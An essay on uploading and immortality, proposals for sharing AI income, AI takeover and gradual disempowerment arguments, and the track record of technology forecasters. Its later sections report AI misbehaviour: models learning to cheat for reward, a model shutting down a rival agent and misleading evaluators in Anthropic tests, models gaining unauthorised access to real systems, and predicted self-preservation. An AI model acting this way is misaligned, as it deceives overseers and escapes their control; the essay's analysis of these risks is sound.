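Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being copied. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death for a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. In the 2020 edition, 28% chose survival and 54% chose death for replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

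### What each view means for immortality

| View | Scan that destroys the brain | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Only living tissue can be conscious | Death, however lifelike the copy | Consciousness ends at some stage |
| A person is a living brain or body | Death, and the start of a new person | Death at some stage |
| A person is a continuing chain of memory and character | Survival | Survival |
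| A person is whoever continues them most closely | Survival, if no closer successor exists | Survival |
| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | What matters continues | What matters continues |

More people accept gradual replacement than copying, but it offers much less protection from death. Suppose a woman survives the replacement and the computer that runs her is later destroyed in a fire. Restoring a back-up makes a copy, so if copies are new people, she is dead. With a 1 in 1,000 risk of such an accident each year, she could expect to live no longer than a person who stopped ageing as a young adult.

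If copying preserves the person, back-ups would greatly reduce the risk of death. Suppose three data centres each hold a copy, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction in any year, and engineers replace a lost copy before the next year begins. If the accidents were independent, all three copies would be lost in the same year about once in a billion years. But a war, a bankruptcy or a deliberate deletion could destroy them all at once.

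Parfit's view makes uploading easier to accept but the promise of immortality less valuable. The links of memory and character between a person today and their successor in a thousand years might be very weak, whether that successor is an upload or a body that never aged. The successor could remember the previous century well and still have almost nothing in common with the original person.

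## AI that provides for humankind

People who stopped ageing or lived on as software would still need power and repairs for centuries, and those with bodies would also need food. Forecasters who expect AI to sustain humankind think people would get all this without working for it. That would require machines that produce goods and maintain themselves without human labour, a rule that gives everybody a share, and a way to make the machines or their owners follow the rule once human work is no longer needed.

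Meeting the first requirement makes the last one harder. Suppose the world has ten billion robots and each needs 20 hours of human repair a year. A mechanic who works 1,800 hours a year can look after 90 of them, so the job takes about 110 million mechanics. They still have to work, but they could stop the machines by going on strike. If the robots learn to repair one another, nobody has to work, but people lose the power to stop the machines by striking. People's share of what the machines produce would then depend on law, ownership or the machines' goals.

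### Sharing the income from machines

Most proposals treat AI as property and share out the income from it. In April 2026 Elon Musk called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" that the federal government would pay by cheque, according to SAN's *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you*. He gave no funding plan, but argued that the cheques would not cause inflation because AI and robots would raise output far faster than the money supply grows.

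Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, made an older and smaller proposal to pay every American adult $1,000 a month, mainly from a value-added tax, according to Enikos' *Έλον Μασκ*. For about 270 million adults, that would now cost $3.2 trillion a year, a tenth of American output. If the government printed the money instead, the money supply of roughly $23 trillion would grow by 14% in the first year. Output would have to grow just as fast to keep prices steady, assuming money changed hands at its usual rate, but it usually grows by only 2 to 3% a year. Printing $100,000 a year for each adult, closer to what most people would call a high income, would more than double the money supply in a year.

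Printing money would also put the cost on the wrong people. If output soared and the money supply stayed the same, prices would fall, and anyone with cash or fixed savings could buy more. New money would cancel that gain, while robot owners, who hold their wealth in shares and factories, would mostly escape the cost.

Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) objects that the payments would create the joblessness they are meant to relieve, since machines have taken over tasks for 300 years without reducing the number of jobs. The investor Marc Andreessen has similarly warned that people would lose the incentive to be productive. These objections apply to a transition in which the economy still needs nurses and electricians. If machines could do every job, the economy would lose nothing when people stopped working.

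Altman's ideas have moved from income towards ownership. In 2025 he imagined AI companies producing 20 quintillion tokens a year (a token is a piece of text, typically part of a word). The companies would sell 60% as usual, and everyone in the world would get an equal share of the rest, about a billion tokens each. At a dollar per million tokens, a person could sell a year's allowance for $1,000. But that income would fall as AI got cheaper, to $10 if the price dropped a hundredfold, even though AI progress is supposed to make people rich.

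An ownership stake avoids this problem as long as AI companies stay profitable. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes Altman as wanting "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that by May 2026 he thought fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and favoured shares of computing power or public wealth funds. OpenAI has proposed a fund that would automatically give citizens a stake in AI companies and infrastructure, along with higher taxes on business. Amodei would pay for long-term income support by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains.

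Public funds of this kind already exist. Since the 1990s, Norway has invested its oil revenue in a fund now worth more than $350,000 per citizen. A global fund worth as much per person would require about 25 years of current world output, so it could be built only after the economic growth it is meant to share.

The most concrete step by an AI company came in October 2026, when Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that might make direct payments to particular groups (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline, who would qualify or when the fund would pay.

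Business Today also mentions a report that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, the 5% would be worth $100 billion, or a one-time sum of about $12 for each person in the world. If the company then grew a hundredfold, and each step required a 50% rise in value over the one before, there would be 11 steps. If the board approved every addition, the fund could reach 27% of the shares, worth about $6,600 per person. The company would then be worth more than the world now produces in a year.

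None of these plans settles who would be eligible. Federal cheques would go to Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, and most countries have no large AI company to tax.

### Machines as guardians

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants developers to build AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby, an arrangement that does not depend on ownership (Fortune, 2025). At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that capable AI agents would soon try to stay alive and gain more control, and that people would fail if they tried to dominate them. He considers mother and baby the only example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

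Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to build such an AI, according to Entrepreneur. The comparison also leaves out that maternal care evolved over millions of years, in animals whose offspring carried their genes. A baby's cry works because the mother already has the instinct to answer it, whereas humans would have to design that instinct into an AI more powerful than they are.

Hinton also says that people can fire an assistant but can't fire their mother. A critic in TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist and objects to its assumption that care is feminine. A guardian that nobody can dismiss also poses a practical problem, because although it is safe from foolish or greedy owners, nobody could correct it if its care turned out to be slightly wrong.

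The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a dozen possible futures with advanced AI. In five of them, people might live without needing to work.

| Tegmark's name for the future | Who is in charge | How people live |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian utopia | People, with no superintelligence | Nobody owns property and everyone has a guaranteed income |
| Enslaved god | The people who have confined a superintelligence | As well or as badly as those people choose |
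| Protector god | A superintelligence that hides itself | It improves their lives while letting them feel in control |
| Benevolent dictator | A superintelligence that rules openly | It provides for them and enforces strict rules |
| Zookeeper | A superintelligence | It keeps some of them, who feel like animals in a zoo |

A zookeeper AI might feed people as well as a protector god AI would, but the two would want different things for them. People could not replace either one if they were unhappy with it. The enslaved god comes closest to what AI companies say they are building, and it leaves everyone else dependent on whoever controls it.

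### What a small share would buy

If machines raised world output a hundredfold and people kept 1% of it, their total income would be the same as before. With 10% they would be ten times richer, and with 0.1% they would have a tenth of their former income. The owners, or the machines, would decide how to use the rest.

People's total income can therefore rise even as their share of output shrinks. If output grew by 20% a year, it would increase about a hundredfold in 25 years, and people's income would rise as long as their share fell by less than about 17% a year.

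This reasoning works for goods that machines can multiply, such as clothes, films and medicines, but nobody can multiply land a hundredfold. The table assumes that everyone, including the machines' owners, spends a tenth of their income renting land.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 100 | 10,000 |
| People's income | 100 | 100 |
| Rent for all the land | 10 | 1,000 |
| Land people get by spending a tenth of their income | All of it | 1% |
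| Land people get by spending everything | All of it | 10% |

The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. One per cent of that is 19 square metres and 10% is 190, both less than the roughly 300 square metres needed to feed someone entirely on potatoes, even with good yields. People could therefore have the same income as today, with cheap medicine and endless entertainment, and still be unable to afford food.

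Energy is less scarce than land, since the sunlight that reaches the ground carries several thousand times as much energy as people use. But collecting it takes land and equipment, and people would compete with machines for the energy collected. The world uses about 2,400 watts per person for all purposes, enough to run three high-end AI chips. If running the chips earned more than a person could pay for the same power, a market would direct the power to the chips.

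The outcome depends on how much land the owners want. If the owners spent only 1% of their income on land, because they preferred software or built in space, people spending a tenth of theirs would get about 9% of it. Better greenhouses could also feed people from much less land. The most important assumption in the table is that people own none of the land. If people owned all of it, they would collect the rent of 1,000, ten times their former income, even with no other share in what machines produce.

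### Why the sharing might stop

#### AI with aims of its own

Any plan to share the income from machines assumes that the machines do what their owners want. In an older interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which groups of people still compete but leave earning money and fighting wars to AI systems that act for them. People would then live on what their AI systems earn, which works only if those systems hand it over.

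Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent systems would not provide for people. Engineers train an AI until its behaviour looks right, but they do not choose the goals that produce that behaviour. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to depart from its makers' intentions in equally odd ways once it has the power to. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, so a superintelligence would take what people need to live. They conclude that governments should stop anyone from building one.

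Much depends on how large the mismatch is and whether engineers can find it in time. People still love their children, although evolution shaped that feeling as blindly as it shaped the taste for sugar. Developers can also test weaker systems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers would get only one try with the first AI able to overpower humanity, and that success with weaker systems is little evidence of how it would behave.

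Christiano, who helped invent the main method for training chatbots from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has long been more optimistic than they are. But in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The 80,000 Hours newsletter published the lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

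His reasoning starts from training that rewards AI for high scores. Models learn to cheat to get them, and when developers penalise this, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He hopes the real chance is much lower because they will take more care.

Christiano says that no model or comparable past event supports any figure, and that each one is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. The warning is therefore an informed judgement, and the evidence about how models behave in training has to be assessed separately.

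#### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could endanger people without rebelling. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. A café, for example, sells coffee to workers who can afford it because someone pays them for useful work. If AI does the useful work, these systems no longer need people in the same way, and there is no precedent for this in earlier technology.

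Competition would drive the change, because companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose to faster rivals, as Growiec and Prettner also expect. Employers would also save money, since governments tax and regulate human labour far more heavily than AI. Young people would have less reason to train for work that AI might soon do, which would increase the need for AI. Companies could spend their growing profits on influencing the politicians and media who might otherwise slow them down.

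Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the absolute case, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, or companies stop making necessities because selling to machines is more profitable.

Culture could change in the same way. Beliefs that ruined their followers have usually died out with them, which has limited the damage, but ideas that AI systems spread among themselves would not have that limit.

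The argument is weakest in moving from people owning machines to people losing control of them. If people own every company and AI system, the profits belong to people, who choose how to spend them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. That is plausible for small shareholders, who already have little influence over companies, but less so for a government or majority owner that can still replace the management.

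*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. Millions of people with falling incomes might vote for restrictions, or riot, long before they became powerless. Slow change gives them time to react, but it also makes each step seem too small to fight over. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

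#### States that live on AI instead of taxpayers

Governments could also lose their reasons to look after people. Drago argues in *The Intelligence Curse* that AGI will resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because a few rich organisations will control it. The comparison draws on the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with great natural wealth to be badly governed. A government that lives on oil revenue can manage without educating its people or keeping them healthy, whereas one that depends on income tax has a reason to do both.

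Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after companies found oil there in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979. Norway's citizens benefited greatly from oil. The country was already a stable democracy with honest courts when the oil arrived, so its voters could decide how to use the money.

The statistical evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. Several studies have found that oil-rich countries are less democratic than others, but many of these countries were authoritarian before they found oil. A 2011 paper by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian.

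The Gulf monarchies are the closest existing examples of a society that provides for its members without needing their work. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and education, and most employed citizens have government jobs. Foreigners, who make up about two thirds of the population, do most of the other work and receive much less. In 2024 the emir suspended parliament, and the government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and with it many of the benefits.

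Kuwait shows that a government can be generous to people whose labour it doesn't need, but can also change its mind about who deserves that generosity. An AI-rich government might have even less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil states still need foreign buyers and workers, and soldiers who might refuse an order, but a state with capable machines might need none of them.

### What could make the promise last

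Norway's history suggests that people should secure their share while they still have bargaining power. Workers can still strike and voters can still remove a government, so a law passed today could give every citizen a stake in land, AI companies or data centres before these produce most of the world's income. Citizens would then have a legal claim that doesn't depend on each year's budget.

Legal claims can still weaken. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, under a formula set in state law. In 2016 the state was short of money, and the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. The state's highest court upheld the cut, and politicians have decided the amount each year since, even though almost every voter receives the dividend.

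Promises that companies make to themselves are easier to change. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi describes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints, including that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility, and listed decisions that had cost it money, such as holding back its most capable models for months while it improved their safeguards. Calvin and Amodei can both be right about the past, but a company that can revise its safety rules when circumstances change can also revise a discretionary addition to a charitable fund.

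Another reply is that supporting everyone would become cheap. If output grew a thousandfold, everyone could have today's average income for 0.1% of the total, and even mildly kind owners or machines might give that much. Foreign aid provides a rough test. Rich countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in 2024, and most have never met the 0.7% target that the United Nations set in 1970, although they have become far richer since. If owners gave the same share of an economy a hundred times larger than today's, each person would get about a third of today's world average income, or roughly $4,700 a year. That is well above extreme poverty, but land would cost far more than it does now.

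Yudkowsky objects to the idea that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because it would give up so little by doing so. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. In a 2024 essay, he compared asking a superintelligence to give up that light with asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman who then had about $170 billion, for the same fraction of his fortune, or $77. Arnault could easily afford to give that away, but his wealth alone is no reason to expect him to. The comparison leaves open whether an AI that had learned from human writing might care about people a little, which would be enough if the sacrifice were that small.

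### How far today's systems can be trusted

Both the guardian and the obedient machine require progress in alignment. Anthropic publishes more evidence about this than most companies. Its August 2026 report raised the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In one experiment, several AI agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. The model also misled evaluators about the quality of its work. Anthropic designed these tests to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

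METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

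Machines that could run farms, power stations and factories without people would, almost by definition, be capable of catastrophic harm. The main reason for trusting today's models, that they lack this capability, would therefore no longer apply once machines could provide for humankind.

METR had much fuller access for a second review, which covered the risks from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Even a well-designed rule based on such a threshold fails if the people applying it don't notice when the models cross it.

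There is also evidence that developers can find serious failures. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases and found no others as severe. Its first, narrower search had missed one of the four.

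Searches like this catch what a model has already done, but they provide less evidence about what it would do with more power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour does not show how it would treat people who could no longer switch it off.

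A provider would also have to stay trustworthy far longer than any test lasts. An arrangement with a 1% chance of breaking down each year would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Even a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years would require a yearly risk of 0.1%. That is about a young adult's yearly risk of death today, so for people who had stopped ageing, an arrangement with a 1% yearly risk of breaking down could be a greater danger than accidents and disease.

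## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

No one will know for a long time whether machines can provide for people for centuries. But writers have been forecasting technology decades ahead since at least the 1940s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Their record is the best evidence of how far to trust today's forecasts, although it is hard to measure.

### What a judge needs

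To score a forecast fairly, an impartial judge needs a clear claim, a date and a baseline, meaning a simple rival method that shows how hard the forecast was. In 1972, for example, a forecaster expected carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but the actual figure was about 370. A straight line through the measurements for 1960 and 1972 gives about 352, so the forecast was too high but closer than this baseline.

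Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes that forecast as an example of a precise one. He wanted to know how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, but found he could learn very little from past ones. Many are too vague to judge easily. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and a judge would have to decide whether a chess computer counted. Forecasters also seldom say how confident they are, and different forecasters rarely answer the same questions.

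An error made at 95% confidence is worse than one made at 55%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, accounts for this by averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. If a forecaster makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 45 right, the correct ones score 0.0025 each and the wrong ones 0.9025, for an average of about 0.50, twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

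Most singularity forecasts fail several of these requirements. De Grey and Kurzweil have both suggested that the first person to reach 1,000 may already be alive, which nobody can refute until everyone now living has died. Altman's gradual singularity has no deadline, so a judge could never rule that it had not happened. Kurzweil chose 2045 but has since changed his definition of the event. Forecasts of something that has never occurred also have no obvious baseline.

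Forecasts about AI can be more definite. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) began his yearly review of them. Brooks judges his own predictions, but the dates let readers check his assessments.

### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He first graded 108 of its predictions for 2009, judging 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% together, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and gave himself a score of 86%.

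Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, split Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). A second group of volunteers, recruited through a different website, rated them more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results.

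| Judge | Year forecast | Statements | True or nearly true | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Most of the disagreement about Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 comes from how generously the judges read them. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore music players as pins. He also predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and counted cameras and music players as computers. If the predictions can be read this loosely, they told a reader in 1999 little about what to expect.

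In a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong instructed volunteers to ask whether someone in 1999 who believed a prediction could have profited from it, and not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. Other rules were lenient. Volunteers allowed predictions two extra years, until 2011, and did not mark obvious statements down. For example, Kurzweil predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks for a failed prediction.

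Commenters on the results suggested that volunteers might have been too harsh because they didn't know how far the newest technology had spread. That could explain part of the gap for 2009, but it hardly explains the result for 2019, when the volunteers rated more than half of the statements plainly false. The only five statements they agreed on unanimously were about virtual reality, such as phone calls that project a lifelike person into the room, and they rated all five false. They gave their best rating to the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue.

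In a 2022 review, the software engineer Dan Luu argued that even these scores were too high. Armstrong had added up all the votes, although some volunteers had rated far more statements than others. Luu averaged the votes on each 2019 statement instead and found that only 3 of the 105 came out as true. But averaging pushes statements on which people disagree towards the middle. Only 32 statements (30%) came out as false by the same method, so most fell in between.

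Luu also graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. The correct ones tended to be safe, such as the prediction that cochlear implants would be widely used. This is a more damaging criticism than the low score, because those predictions would probably have come true without any law of accelerating returns.

#### Late or wrong

Kurzweil counts a prediction that comes true a few years late as "essentially correct", but how far the Singularity might slip past his date of 2045 depends on whether delays grow with the length of the forecast. If he is always ten years early, it moves to 2055, and if change takes twice as long as he expects, counting from 2005, it moves to 2085. His ten-year forecasts did better than his twenty-year ones, which suggests the later date, since a fixed delay should lower the accuracy of both about equally. This evidence is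 weak because different people judged the two sets.

Kurzweil's most accurate predictions have been about software. His first book forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out in 2020 that live captions and translation apps had arrived roughly when Kurzweil expected, while computer chips made of carbon nanotubes had not.

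Kurzweil's predictions about the body have slipped furthest. Luu recalls that in 2001 Kurzweil expected that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. He now expects this in 2032, so his date has moved 21 years later in the 25 years since.

### Other futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people are bad at predicting the distant future. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to examine predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for having been right, so the sample would not favor successful forecasters. Arb searched 475 documents and scored hundreds of predictions.

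In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses. He gives separate figures for predictions about what technology would be able to do. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture.

| Writer | All predictions correct | What technology could do | Effects on the economy or culture |
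|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 47% | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 32% | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |
| Together | 44% | 51% (110 of 216) | 35% (61 of 173) |

All three were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than what effects it would have. In 1964 Asimov correctly forecast that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens and that only unmanned craft would have reached Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

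Karnofsky takes forecasts about AI seriously because he considers this record "fine" and because AI forecasters have worked much harder than novelists guessing in an article. Luu objects that near misses are still wrong. Counting them and ambiguous cases as wrong would lower the overall scores to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Luu also found that Arb had given credit for statements that something "may well" happen, which cannot be wrong.

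The larger problem is that nobody knows what score a sensible guesser would have achieved. Arb's scorers rated how difficult each prediction had been, but only decades later. By their ratings, Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, which would be impressive if the ratings are sound, and Heinlein got 1 of 17. Scores also depend on the judge. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used AI models to repeat the exercise on one Asimov article. Of the 10 predictions that matched Arb's, the models gave 7 the same score and were generally harsher on the rest.

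Luu's own review covered well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, and several others were too vague to grade. Luu blames futurists' habit of applying one big idea, such as Moore's law, to subjects they barely understood, and their failure to study past mistakes. The more accurate forecasters Luu found knew their fields in depth. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. Luu's explanation is plausible, but he chose the accurate forecasters from memory, so the comparison cannot show that expertise made the difference.

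The most famous professional forecast of the period was *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Judges in a 2002 study found about 45% of them accurate. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Muehlhauser takes "very likely" to mean 90 to 95% confidence. On that reading, Kahn and Wiener would have scored better by giving every innovation a 50% chance, like the forecaster in the Brier example. Karnofsky replies that they were overconfident but still made interesting predictions that often came true. Their forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, far better than those in other fields.

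The political scientist Philip Tetlock has run the most careful tests of forecasting, mostly on politics and economics. He has said that expert accuracy falls towards chance about five years out, although Muehlhauser found that the decline in the published data was smaller than he had assumed. In a 2023 study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, Tetlock and his colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Forecasters therefore have long-range skill in some subjects, but can't easily tell in advance which ones.

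### Whether people date salvation to their own lifetimes

Critics often suspect that forecasters of the singularity choose dates that would save their own lives. The idea goes back to 1993, when Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the dates people had publicly predicted for mind uploading with the years in which those people would turn 70. According to her colleague Brooks, the dates matched in every case, but Maes did not keep her data. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

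Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Of the 95 predictions they examined, 55 came from forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate. Only 12 of those 55 predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

That test addresses a very strict version of the law. Someone who hopes to be saved needs the technology to arrive before they die, but not necessarily just before. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a better test, which is to check whether older people predict shorter waits. A 30-year-old hoping for rescue can wait 50 years for it, but a 70-year-old cannot. In a corrected version of the same data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

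Both tests used predictions of human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone from death. AI Impacts suggests that the law could still hold for predictions of uploading or the singularity. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, will be between 81 and 87 in the years he gives for escape velocity. Vinge, who died in 2024 at 79, would have been between 60 and 86 in the period he forecast for superhuman intelligence. Two cases are too few to confirm the law, and Kurzweil originally forecast escape velocity for 2011, when he would have been 63 and could have expected to live for years more.

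Armstrong and Sotala found better support for another suspicion, that people always predict human-level AI in about 20 years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date about 20 years away is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that they won't soon be embarrassed if it proves wrong. Forecasters could also choose it honestly, as a round figure for something they expect to see but cannot yet plan.

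### What surveys of AI researchers measure

Public predictions come from people who want to make them, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that their dates are earlier than those similar people give in surveys. Surveys reduce this bias, but small changes in a question can move the answer by decades.

AI Impacts and its collaborators ran the largest such survey in late 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance, with the results of two earlier surveys.

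| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two dates are inconsistent, because machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later. One likely reason for the gap is that, before asking the second group about full automation, the survey asked them about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had them name a job that machines would be among the last to do. People who have just pictured a difficult job may find full automation harder to believe, but nobody knows which question gives the better forecast.

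The dates also moved between surveys. In the year after ChatGPT's release, the forecast date for automating every task came forward by 13 years, and the date for every occupation by 48. New evidence should change forecasts, but a change this large suggests that many of the original answers were little more than guesses. The survey medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations therefore reflect how researchers felt about AI at the time, and are weak evidence about when full automation will arrive.

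### Forecasts that AI progress overtook

Early forecasters of AI were usually too optimistic. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins its case studies with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers thought ten scientists could make significant progress on machine language and reasoning in one summer. Since about 2020, many forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress, most clearly in mathematics.

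In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. They expected the best AI to score about 13% by mid-2022 and to pass 50% in 2025. A Google model scored 50% in June 2022.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on political and economic questions in Tetlock's tournaments, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. The experts gave it a 9% chance of happening by 2025 and the superforecasters 2%, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Despite their records, the superforecasters did worse than the experts.

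Research mathematics followed within about a year. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analyst who writes as djbinder found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most in mathematicians' papers had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the earlier record for a whole year was four.

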